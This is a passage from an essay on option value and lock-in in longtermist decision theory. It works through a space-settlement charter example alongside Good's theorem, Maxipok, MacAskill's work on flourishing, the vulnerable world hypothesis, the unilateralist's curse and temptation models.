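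Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning favours caution, known as the irreversibility effect, when the choice is between full development and none. Their proof does not apply if the delegates are deciding what share of the territory to release. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

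### More evidence and more options

So far the delegates have learned the state for certain, but a theorem from philosophy covers weaker evidence. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything we know about the race. If a probability just expresses how far some evidence supports a claim, both figures are correct. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before acting. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a closely related argument published in 1931 by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

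The proof extends the inequality above. Let k be a possible result of an observation and P(k) its probability. Then

Σ P(k) × max E[value | k] ≥ max Σ P(k) × E[value | k],

where each maximum is over the acts available. On the left the agent picks the best act for each result, and on the right the agent picks one act in advance. Whatever the result, the agent can still do what they would have done without it, and will switch only if another act now looks better. The two sides are equal if a single act is best whatever the observation shows.

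Suppose the delegates appoint a commission that will report which state holds, and that it is right with probability r in either state. If they adopt A when it reports state 1 and B when it reports state 2, their expected value is 12 + 80r. A commission that is right 80 per cent of the time gives them 76, for an option value of 16. One that is right 60 per cent of the time gives them 60, the same as adopting A at once. A less reliable commission may still be informative, but it has no option value because they should adopt A whatever it reports. The delegates already lean towards A, so the commission is useful only if a report of state 2 would change their minds.

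Good's theorem assumes that the observation is free and does not change what is observed. It also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities and revises them correctly. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, on the plausible theories of how such agents should decide. For example, a delegate might be able to say only that state 1 has a probability between 30 and 80 per cent. Few people have an exact probability for a moral view, so this exception matters a good deal for arguments that rest on moral uncertainty.

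Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked how people rank sets of options when they will choose from them later. In Kreps's account, a set is at least as good as any smaller set within it, and two sets combined may be better than either alone. The second possibility is common among people who expect to learn, but the traditional rule of valuing a set by its best member excludes it. For the delegates, {A} is worth 60, {B} 44 and {A, B} 92. As the theorem described earlier implies, someone with such a ranking acts as if they had a list of preferences they might later hold.

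Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the model so that a person's ranking of sets determines this list of possible future preferences almost uniquely. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer commitment, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake. For such people, a larger set may be worse even before they choose from it.

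### What the figure of 32 depends on

The calculation for the charters depends on four conditions, and in practice each may hold only in part:

- The options survive. If a rival might seize the territory during the ten years and leave the delegates with nothing, waiting is worth less than adopting A once the chance of this exceeds about 35 per cent. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where delay avoids spending money irreversibly on controls but may allow irreversible warming. Waiting then closes some options while it preserves others.
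- The delegates learn. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what planners learn does not depend on whether they develop the land, which is reasonable for a plant that botanists can study where it grows. It is less reasonable for space settlement, since the delegates may be unable to find out how distant settlements behave until some exist. A provisional rule that permitted small trial settlements, with no permanent claims, might teach them more than one that banned settlement altogether.
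- The later choosers use the right standard. In Kreps's model, people value flexibility because their preferences may change, whether or not the new preferences are better. If successors come to like charter B through a change of fashion, that is no evidence that the world is in state 2, and letting them choose may be worth less than adopting A today.
- Waiting is cheap. Suppose that adopting A now would bring an extra 40 during the ten years. Adopting it would then be worth 100, against 92 for waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse here. Arrow and Fisher's measures what learning adds if we wait, which is still 32. The version used for business investments measures the net value of waiting, and here the delegates would lose 8 by waiting.

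The online forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay can be better than acting now only if we expect to decide on better information or expect the act itself to become more beneficial. The second reason can apply even if nobody learns anything. The delegates might already be sure that A is best and still wait until spacecraft are safer, but they would be waiting because they expect A to improve, and would not need to keep B available.

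### Expected value and the chance of a good future

If all four conditions hold, adding an option can't lower the expected value of the future, because the choosers can ignore it. But it can make a good future less likely. Suppose the delegates' successors receive a charter D that has a 30 per cent chance of producing a future worth 400 and otherwise produces one worth 0. The odds are the same in both states, and nobody can discover in advance how D will turn out. Its expected value is 120, so successors who maximise expected value will choose it in either state. This raises the expected value of the future from 92 to 120, but if a good future is one worth at least 80, the chance of one falls from 100 to 30 per cent.

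Successors who cared only about the chance of a good future would not choose D. Their chance would stay at 100 per cent, but they would give up 28 in expected value. The inequality guarantees only that a new option will not lower whatever the choosers maximise. People who use options as a proxy therefore need to say whether they want a high expected value or a high chance of a good future, since a new option can raise one and lower the other.

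The chance of a good future can also fall because people choose imperfectly. Consider a chooser who finds a good option half the time, if there is one, and otherwise picks at random from the whole set. If g of the n options are good, and g is at least 1, the chance of a good choice is

½ + ½ × g/n.

If none of the options is good, the chance is of course zero. The table applies the formula to several sets.

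| Option set | Good options | All options | Chance of a good choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good option in four | 1 | 4 | 62.5% |
| The same set with four bad options added | 1 | 8 | 56.25% |
| The original set with one good option added | 2 | 5 | 70% |
| Four bad options | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Four bad options with one good option added | 1 | 5 | 60% |

Adding four bad options reduces the chance of a good pick from 62.5 per cent to 56.25 per cent. The original options are all still available, but when the chooser picks at random, the pick is less likely to be good. If a set already contains a good option, adding more options helps when the share of good ones among the additions is higher than in the existing set, and hurts when it is lower. Adding two good options and two bad ones to the original four would therefore help, although half of the additions are bad.

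A different rule applies when the existing set contains no good options. Adding at least one good option then raises the chance from zero to more than 50 per cent, however many bad options are added with it. For example, adding one good option and three bad ones to a set of four bad options raises the chance to 56.25 per cent.

People who don't know which of these situations they are in can weigh the possible gain from adding options against the possible loss. Suppose they have four options, of which either one or none is good, and they can add a package of ten that contains exactly one good option. If none of the existing options is good, the package raises the chance of a good outcome from 0 to 53.6 per cent. If one is good, the package lowers the chance from 62.5 to 57.1 per cent. The package is therefore worth adding if the probability that none of the existing options is good is greater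 than 1 in 11. Even a small probability that all our present options are bad can justify adding many more, most of them bad, as long as the new bad options are no worse than the existing ones.

The same model supports caution about closing options. Removing a bad option from the original set would raise the chance from 62.5 per cent to 66.7 per cent. But removing one of the four at random would lower it to 50 per cent, because doing so would remove the good option a quarter of the time. Closing an option to avoid dilution raises the chance only if the probability that it is the good one is below 6.25 per cent.

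These figures depend on how well people choose. If the chooser identified the good option 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random, adding the four bad options would lower the chance of picking the good one only from 92.5 to 91.25 per cent. If every choice were random, adding them would halve that chance, from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

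## Checking whether those who inherit the options will use them well

The delegates valued waiting at 92 because they assumed that their successors would always adopt the better charter. Suppose instead that the successors adopt the better one with probability r and the worse one otherwise, whichever state the world is in. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × [100r + 20(1 − r)] + 0.4 × 80r = 12 + 80r.

Adopting charter A today is worth 60, so waiting is better only if r exceeds 60 per cent. The same formula gave the value of the commission that reports which state holds, but the delegates take a greater risk with successors because they can't overrule them, whereas they can ignore a commission they distrust and adopt A. If the successors do no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 52, so the delegates lose 8 by leaving them the choice.

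The threshold equals the delegates' own chance of being right, since they think A has a 60 per cent chance of being the better charter. With these payoffs, the same is true for any probability p they give to state 1, so waiting beats adopting either charter today only if r is greater than both p and 1 − p. The successors need only be more likely to choose correctly than the delegates are now. Delegates who were 95 per cent sure of A should leave the choice to their successors only if they thought them more than 95 per cent likely to choose correctly.

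### Successors who cannot or will not choose well

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine the option of settling space. Later people can decide whether to do so only if humanity survives, and they can stay at home if they find that settlement would do more harm than good. So even people who suspect that the future will be bad seem to have a reason to prevent extinction.

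To use the option well, later people must understand what space settlement would be like and judge it by values we would accept on reflection. They must also care enough about those values to turn down large economic gains, and coordinate well enough to stop any single group from leaving anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think later people will probably know more than we do and coordinate better, and may well have better values. But unless they improve enough to pass a fairly high threshold in all these respects, they will settle space regardless, and preserving the option will have achieved nothing.

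People who did pass the threshold would probably have settled space humanely anyway. Most of the harm that Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not give up settlement to spare others. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose we are unsure whether preventing harm is far more important than creating value, and unsure who will control the future, and that each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 per cent. The table shows the value of settling space in each case, with staying at home worth 0.

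| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm is far more important | −100 | −10 |
| Creating value is important too | −5 | 100 |

If everyone settles space, the average is −3.75. Good agents who have the option of staying at home will use it in the case worth −10, which raises the average by 2.5, to −1.25. If indifferent agents also stayed at home whenever settlement was harmful, the average would be 25, which is 28.75 higher than if everyone settled. Good agents therefore obtain only about 9 per cent of what the option could be worth. In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put option value at 0.07, on a scale where the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9.

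They still conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider, partly because later agents are much more likely to share our considered values, or to care about unrelated things, than to want the exact opposite. They also note that option value is larger if we doubt the value of the future mainly because we don't know which moral view is right, since good successors could find out. If we doubt it because we expect successors to be selfish, we gain nothing by deferring to them.

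Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers people whose main moral priority is making bad futures less likely. The popular advice to them is to prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy to later generations, who can decline to settle space if the pessimistic views turn out to be right. Gloor objects that under this plan, people will act on those views only if careful, modest altruists end up in control, which is when the views are least needed. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events accidentally passing a point of no return before compassionate people have gained control.

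Gloor gives option value some weight, for three reasons. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long and careful reflection, so people would still have something to prevent. They might also discover that they could do more harm by failing to prevent suffering than by causing it, which would be a new reason for humanity's survival to matter. And if many people come to favour views that prize very good futures, the future may contain more of what those views value than we now expect. Gloor therefore thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not a top priority for someone who gives such optimistic views only a small probability.

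*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* puts the objection as a question: if the inhabitants of a terrible world were able and willing to reflect carefully and agree to end it, why would it be so terrible? One possible answer is that they didn't at first recognise the harm they were doing. Societies have ended great wrongs they once accepted, such as slavery. But many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and a single regime in control of everything would face no outside pressure.

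The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations may prevent them from coordinating later, even if they come to agree. One commenter added that the option-value argument works best for a person whose own options stay open, because humanity as a whole may choose differently from how that person would. The commenter gave the example of machines that want only to fill the universe with paperclips, but first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue. The machines would be using their options carefully, but that would not reassure anyone else.

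Another commenter replied that these objections concern extinction, and asked the author to say so in the title so that readers wouldn't remember the post as showing that keeping options open never works. Preventing extinction preserves an option, but it also brings into existence the people who might misuse it. The delegates, however, will have successors whichever way they vote, so distrusting those successors cannot be a reason to prefer that nobody chooses. It can only be a reason for the delegates to choose now and bind their successors, which would itself be a lock-in.

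The reply therefore limits the conclusion but does not show that successors will choose well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that option value in the general sense can be negative if later agents have bad values or worse judgement. Successors may also fail in the cases where the delegates most need them. Suppose they always choose correctly in state 1, where private owners would govern well, but adopt charter B only a fifth of the time in state 2, because the would-be tyrants already have influence in the assembly. Overall the successors are right 68 per cent of the time, but in most of those cases they adopt A, as the delegates would have done anyway. Waiting is then worth 66.4, so the option value falls from 32 to 6.4.

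### Surviving and settling for less

Successors who are neither cruel nor foolish may still end up with much less than they could have had. The Maxipok rule, which aims only at avoiding existential catastrophe, doesn't account for this possibility. When Bostrom presented the rule in 2013, it was appealing because it gives clear guidance to people who don't know what the best future would be. Like the advice to preserve options, it protects the chance of a good future but leaves later people to bring that future about.

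MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, summarise the case against the rule that they made for Forethought in January 2026. They compare each act x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money under their control. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If catastrophe is worth 0, the gain from x is

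[P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)].

The first term is the existential impact and the second is the trajectory impact. For the strong world government described earlier, the first is 0.01, and the second is −0.05 because all later civilisation loses 5 per cent of its value. The government would be worth this loss only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent. Anyone who follows Maxipok would support it even if it removed a risk of only one in a million.

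Maxipok would work well if the second term were always small compared with the first. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "Dichotomy" for the condition that would ensure this. It holds if the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high value, and if nothing we do can bring about anything in between. We would also need to be able to change the odds of the two groups of futures, and the differences within each group would have to be small compared with the gap between them. Bostrom also wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

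One defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and freedom on an unspoiled Earth. Intuitively, we should not give up this future for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future, however good. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for most futures to come close to it, and high enough that we have not nearly reached it already. A matching floor on badness is also hard to believe in, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Without that floor, bad futures could differ enormously in how bad they were, even if all the good ones were about equally good.

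Another defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the likely alternatives that they are nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that other good uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value. The evidence from human experience is thin. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Twice is far less than a thousand times, although the gap between a person's best experience and an ordinary one may be much larger. However, the perceived strength of light and sound grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that extreme experiences are less exceptional. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best use is so much better than the rest.

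Even if the best use were that much better, different groups might divide the resources of space and use them differently, so the future could have anything from 0 to 100 per cent of its possible value, depending on how much each group held. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued instead that if a vast number of groups settle space, their differences will average out, so the total will be hard to influence and survival until the resources are divided will matter most. This seems right for someone who can affect only a few of the groups, but the delegates are writing the rules by which all the groups will acquire territory, so they can change the average.

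Others in the same discussion defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is all that Bostrom claimed for it. One argued that a single counterexample cannot refute such a rule, and that we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. This commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy: most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best futures leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean avoiding them. If this is true, the world government is an unusual case, but the commenter offered the claim as an intuition, without evidence. Another contributor pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on which values or procedures to lock in. This is a practical advantage of Maxipok, though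 an agreement that is easier to reach may also achieve less.

How much we could lose by surviving but settling for less depends on how good we expect the future to be if we survive. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) defines "surviving" as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "flourishing" as the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. He defines a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least half.

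In MacAskill's illustration, Surviving is 80 per cent and Flourishing is 10 per cent. Removing all risk of catastrophe would make us 20 percentage points more likely to get a future worth 10 per cent of the best, a gain of 2 per cent. Making the future after survival as good as it could be would give us an 80 per cent chance of the missing 90 per cent, a gain of 72 per cent, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

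| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

These gains assume solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill considers Flourishing harder to improve, and concludes only that work on it is about as important as work on Surviving. The figures are also judgements and have changed a good deal. MacAskill first estimated that the future, if we survive, has an expected value of less than 1 per cent of what it might be, then raised the estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. Survival is also less valuable because a world that needs rescuing from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated, so its future is probably worse than average.

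People who want to preserve options need to know why Flourishing is so low. Later people might miss the best futures because an early lock-in ruled those futures out, or because they choose something else even though the best futures are still available. MacAskill's estimate covers both possibilities, but preserving options helps only with the first. If the delegates keep charter B available and their successors understand it perfectly but still prefer the comforts of A, the delegates will have gained nothing by preserving B.

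### Whether people who mean well would agree

Preserving options would be much safer if any reasonably good society tended to improve until it was nearly as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would do so. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while those further out escape. They take his idea to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of possible value is also good enough to achieve 90 per cent. If this is true, Dichotomy holds, and the delegates need only make sure that their successors start out good enough.

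MacAskill and Assadi test the idea by imagining an immortal dictator with secure control of the world. Competition wouldn't force the dictator to adopt any particular way of life, so the future would depend on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A less centralised society could fail in the same ways, or its ancestors' decisions could prevent it from acting on what it had learned. The example refutes the claim that every surviving society would converge, but it doesn't show that convergence is unlikely among people who share power and argue freely.

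Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers that more favourable case. Convergence would produce a near-best future only if most people with power arrived at the correct moral view and were willing to act on it. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, but these goods help with almost any aim, so people can agree on them without sharing deeper values. As technology lets people pursue their aims more exactly, someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants people to get what they desire may favour very different lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

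Moral progress offers a second reason for hope, since most people today think that attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons not to assume that this trend will continue. We naturally prefer modern values because we grew up with them. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War, or because they helped economies to grow. That economic advantage might disappear if machines did all the work. People also won many of these reforms by protesting and organising on their own behalf, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

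#### Whether wealth would make people more moral

Another argument for optimism is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. Economists can represent such a person's satisfaction as

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. Each further dollar of x adds less than the one before, while each dollar of y adds about the same amount. For example, let U = ln x + y/100,000, with both amounts in dollars a year. An extra dollar of x adds 1/x, and an extra dollar of y always adds 1/100,000. This person spends the first $100,000 on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. On $80,000 a year they give nothing, on $200,000 they give half, and on $10 million they give 99 per cent. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even a weak wish to do good could direct most of their resources.

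MacAskill and Assadi accept that most resources may go to wants that are never satisfied, but doubt that these will be wishes to do good. Some people may want to live as long as possible, to collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or to be the richest person alive. One person could achieve that last goal and stop, but if many people share it, each must keep trying to overtake the others. People may also spend without limit on a mistaken ideal, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

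Today's billionaires provide a rough test. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. In the example above, anyone with an income of even $1 million gives 90 per cent. The test is weak, because some billionaires may be saving in order to give later, and because people in the distant future might be far richer than any billionaire today. But it suggests that wealth alone does not make people give a large share of their income.

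#### Whether there is a single answer to agree on

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more general argument against expecting convergence. Suppose first that there are objective moral facts. The correct moral view may strike most people as strange or even alien. Some people will accept it but not act on it, as many of us do when we agree that we ought to give more to charity. If believing a moral claim always motivates people to act on it, those who are content with their lives may prefer not to learn what the correct view is.

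There may instead be no such facts, and the best future for each of us may be the one we would want after reflecting in the way we think best. People start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways, and in that case nothing would lead them to the same conclusion. Even two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet. Small differences matter because each side may think the other's ideal future wastes most of the possible value.

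The first half of this argument rests on a guess, since nobody knows how strange the correct moral view would seem. The second half is stronger, but it assumes that only a narrow range of futures is near-best by each person's standards. Someone who would be almost as happy with a common-sense utopia as with any other future loses little by disagreeing with others about the ideal.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* was more hopeful about people who want to do whatever is best but are unsure what that is. They can treat one another's opinions as evidence, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that if they pool their information, the probabilities they give to different moral views will move closer together. The argument doesn't apply to people with fixed causes. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, no amount of information will resolve their difference.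 Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people are like this and show little interest in finding out what is best. They add that better advice might not change this, since politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook. Their disagreement with the commenter is partly about psychology, so we could study it. The commenter also acknowledged that people who pool their information may still not converge on what is good.

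People may not need to agree if they can trade. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and another wants the greatest possible total happiness. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take every other galaxy within reach, giving each a future close to the best by its own standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is more likely than general agreement to lead to a mostly-great future. Trade works less well if each group wants to fill all of space with something different. It can also fail if some groups threaten to create what others abhor. Another risk is that a few people hold all the power, since there may then be nobody to bargain for the correct view.

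The delegates could use the same idea without knowing which state holds, by writing a charter that reserves some regions for private owners and others for common ownership. This charter would be worth more than the average of A and B if supporters of A and supporters of B cared about different regions, but only the average if they all wanted the same land.

### What would show how reliable the successors are

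The delegates can't observe r, but they can look for evidence on each thing it depends on. They should be most confident about factual learning, leaving aside consequences that nobody can conceive of. They can check how often earlier predictions about settlements were correct, and whether forecasts improved as data came in. They can also check what happened when past temporary commitments came up for renewal. Their estimate of r would rise if assemblies changed course when the evidence changed, and fall if assemblies usually renewed commitments that suited those who had gained from them.

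A general record of good decisions is not enough, because the successors could be right 60 per cent of the time by adopting A without thinking. The delegates should look especially at cases where the evidence went against the existing favourite or the interests of those deciding. For the two charters, the most useful figure is how often assemblies have ruled against powerful private owners when they should have. The delegates would learn little about this from even a long record of sound decisions about harmless owners.

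Values are harder to test because nobody has a list of correct answers. If groups with different starting points reflected separately and came to similar views, this would be some evidence that good reasons had led them there. The delegates would still have to rule out other explanations, such as pressure to conform. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. An observer who saw only this change might mistake it for the result of moral reflection. Changes that people made freely and against their own interests are better evidence, though people can also make sacrifices for a mistaken cause.

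Successors may work out what is right and still not do it, so the delegates need evidence that they will do both. Suppose the successors have an 80 per cent chance of working out which charter is better and a 70 per cent chance of following their own conclusion, and that they adopt the worse charter if they fail at either. Then r is only 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. Waiting would be worth 56.8, less than adopting A today, even though both probabilities are well above the threshold.

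The delegates can also influence r, since they partly decide who will choose and how. They might prevent any one country or company from gaining control of the assembly, or pay for studies of both charters by people with no claim to land. If such measures made the successors 85 per cent likely to act on their conclusions, rather than 70 per cent, r would rise to 68 per cent and waiting would be worth 66.4.

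## Looking for options that do harm

Suppose the delegates manage to make their successors 90 per cent likely to adopt the better charter. Waiting is then worth 12 + 80 × 0.9 = 84, well above the 60 they would get by adopting charter A today. But this assumes that the successors can choose only between the two charters. Suppose that under the provisional rule they could also license companies to steer asteroids towards the Earth for mining, and that doing so would end in a disaster worth −500. Charter A would ban the practice for good. If q is the chance that the successors issue the licences, waiting is worth

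(1 − q) × 84 + q × (−500) = 84 − 584q.

This falls below 60 once q exceeds 24/584, or about 4.1 per cent. If the successors never confused the two charters, the threshold would rise only to 5.4 per cent, so making them better judges of the charters does little to offset the danger of a ruinous third choice.

The threshold also assumes that charter A removes the danger. If the disaster is equally likely whichever way the delegates vote, adopting A is worth 60 − 560q. For any q below 1, that is less than the value of waiting. So the delegates should ask how much waiting raises the probability of the disaster.

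The licences do harm because the successors might issue them by mistake. An option can also do harm if somebody else takes it, or if its existence changes how people behave, even when nobody takes it.

### Inventions that nobody can withdraw

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far by luck.

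An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that people could make one more easily by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but students would work out the secret, foreign scientists would rediscover it, and the authorities would never find all the materials. Even if nearly everyone declined to build a bomb, the few who built one would destroy cities.

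The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing even crimes that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, and countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade, so it may not amount to an existential catastrophe.

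Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups become able to do more damage over time. He also warned that reasoning from unlikely, extreme cases may lead to bad policy. The lack of data is a good answer to anyone who claims that the danger is already rising, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a single discovery could create the danger without continuing any trend.

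Adding an option can be irreversible, just as closing one can. As Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." People who put off a dangerous invention can still make it later, but once they make it, they can never return to a world without it. Option value is therefore a reason to delay any invention that might be a black ball from the urn.

Protection can have drawbacks too. Bostrom argues that coping with black balls in general would require far stronger global governance and preventive policing, including constant surveillance of everyone in some cases. Such a system would close many harmless options and might itself become a lock-in. Some narrower measures would close far fewer options. For example, a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines.

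### Many people who could each act alone

A group can take a harmful option even if nearly everyone in it judges correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each carry out some initiative whatever the others think. Suppose the initiative is harmful, and each of n agents has an independent chance p of mistakenly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

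1 − (1 − p)^n.

In one of their examples, the initiative is worth −1, and the agents' errors in estimating its value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the initiative to be worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. With twenty, the number of countries in their imagined case of cooling the Earth with sulphate particles, it is about 97 per cent.

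The formula also lowers the delegates' threshold for each company. If ten companies could each steer an asteroid without a licence, the total chance of ruin would pass 4.1 per cent once each company had an independent 0.42 per cent chance of causing it. Companies with the same information will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true total would probably be lower than the formula gives.

The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a real case of an option that did harm. Many people could have brought them, and in 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two. They multiplied into a widely hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland.

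Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One method is to act only on a higher estimate of the initiative's value. In a version of their model with four agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, whereas a lone agent would need only a positive one. If the true value is −1, this lowers the chance of a mistake from 50 to about 9 per cent. A majority vote works even better, lowering the chance with five agents from 58 to 3 per cent.

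Giving every agent a veto creates the opposite problem. If an initiative is worth +1 and any of five agents can block it, the chance that at least one does is again 58 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to preserving an option that many people could close. If any of twenty countries can end the provisional rule by launching settlers, the delegates' successors may never get to choose between the charters.

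Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have often done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most others who had access to them. They suggest that we may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse would have partly corrected for that deference. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone more generally. The case for acting alone is strongest when others can undo a mistake, which was not possible with the rabbits.

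### Options that weaken a bargainer

An option can do harm even if nobody takes it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) writes that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". He describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. A seller who knows this can hold out for nearly that much. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away. A seller who would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to give in. The buyer gets the lower price because he gave up the option of paying more.

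The tactic can fail. The seller might pay the third person to cancel the bet. The seller might also have made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, and if neither side learns of the other's commitment in time, there is no sale.

The delegates could face a similar situation if a country threatened to launch settlers unless it received the best territory. The threat may work if the assembly can amend the provisional rule by a simple vote. If the assembly cannot amend the rule for ten years, it has nothing to offer, and the country may not bother to make the threat.

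This gives the assembly a reason to bind itself, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole is better off with fewer options. Schelling is writing about the side of bargaining in which one party's gain is the other's loss. If the buyer saves the $4,000, the seller loses it. The world gains if commitments discourage destructive threats, and loses if they produce a stalemate.

### Temptations that people resist

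Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study a person who prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant even if she is sure she could resist the hamburger elsewhere, because resisting is unpleasant. They value a menu A at

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the meals on the menu. Here u(x) is how good a meal is when nothing else is available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 1 for the vegetarian meal and 5 for the hamburger. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10 + 1 − 1 = 10. If both are on the menu, she still chooses the vegetarian meal, since 10 + 1 is more than 4 + 5. But the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6, because resisting the hamburger costs her 4.

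In Kreps's model of flexibility, no menu is worse than a smaller menu it contains, so adding options never does harm. The economist Robert Strotz introduced an older theory in 1955, in which people restrict their future choices because they expect their preferences to change. On that theory, someone who expects to choose well has no reason to avoid a larger menu.

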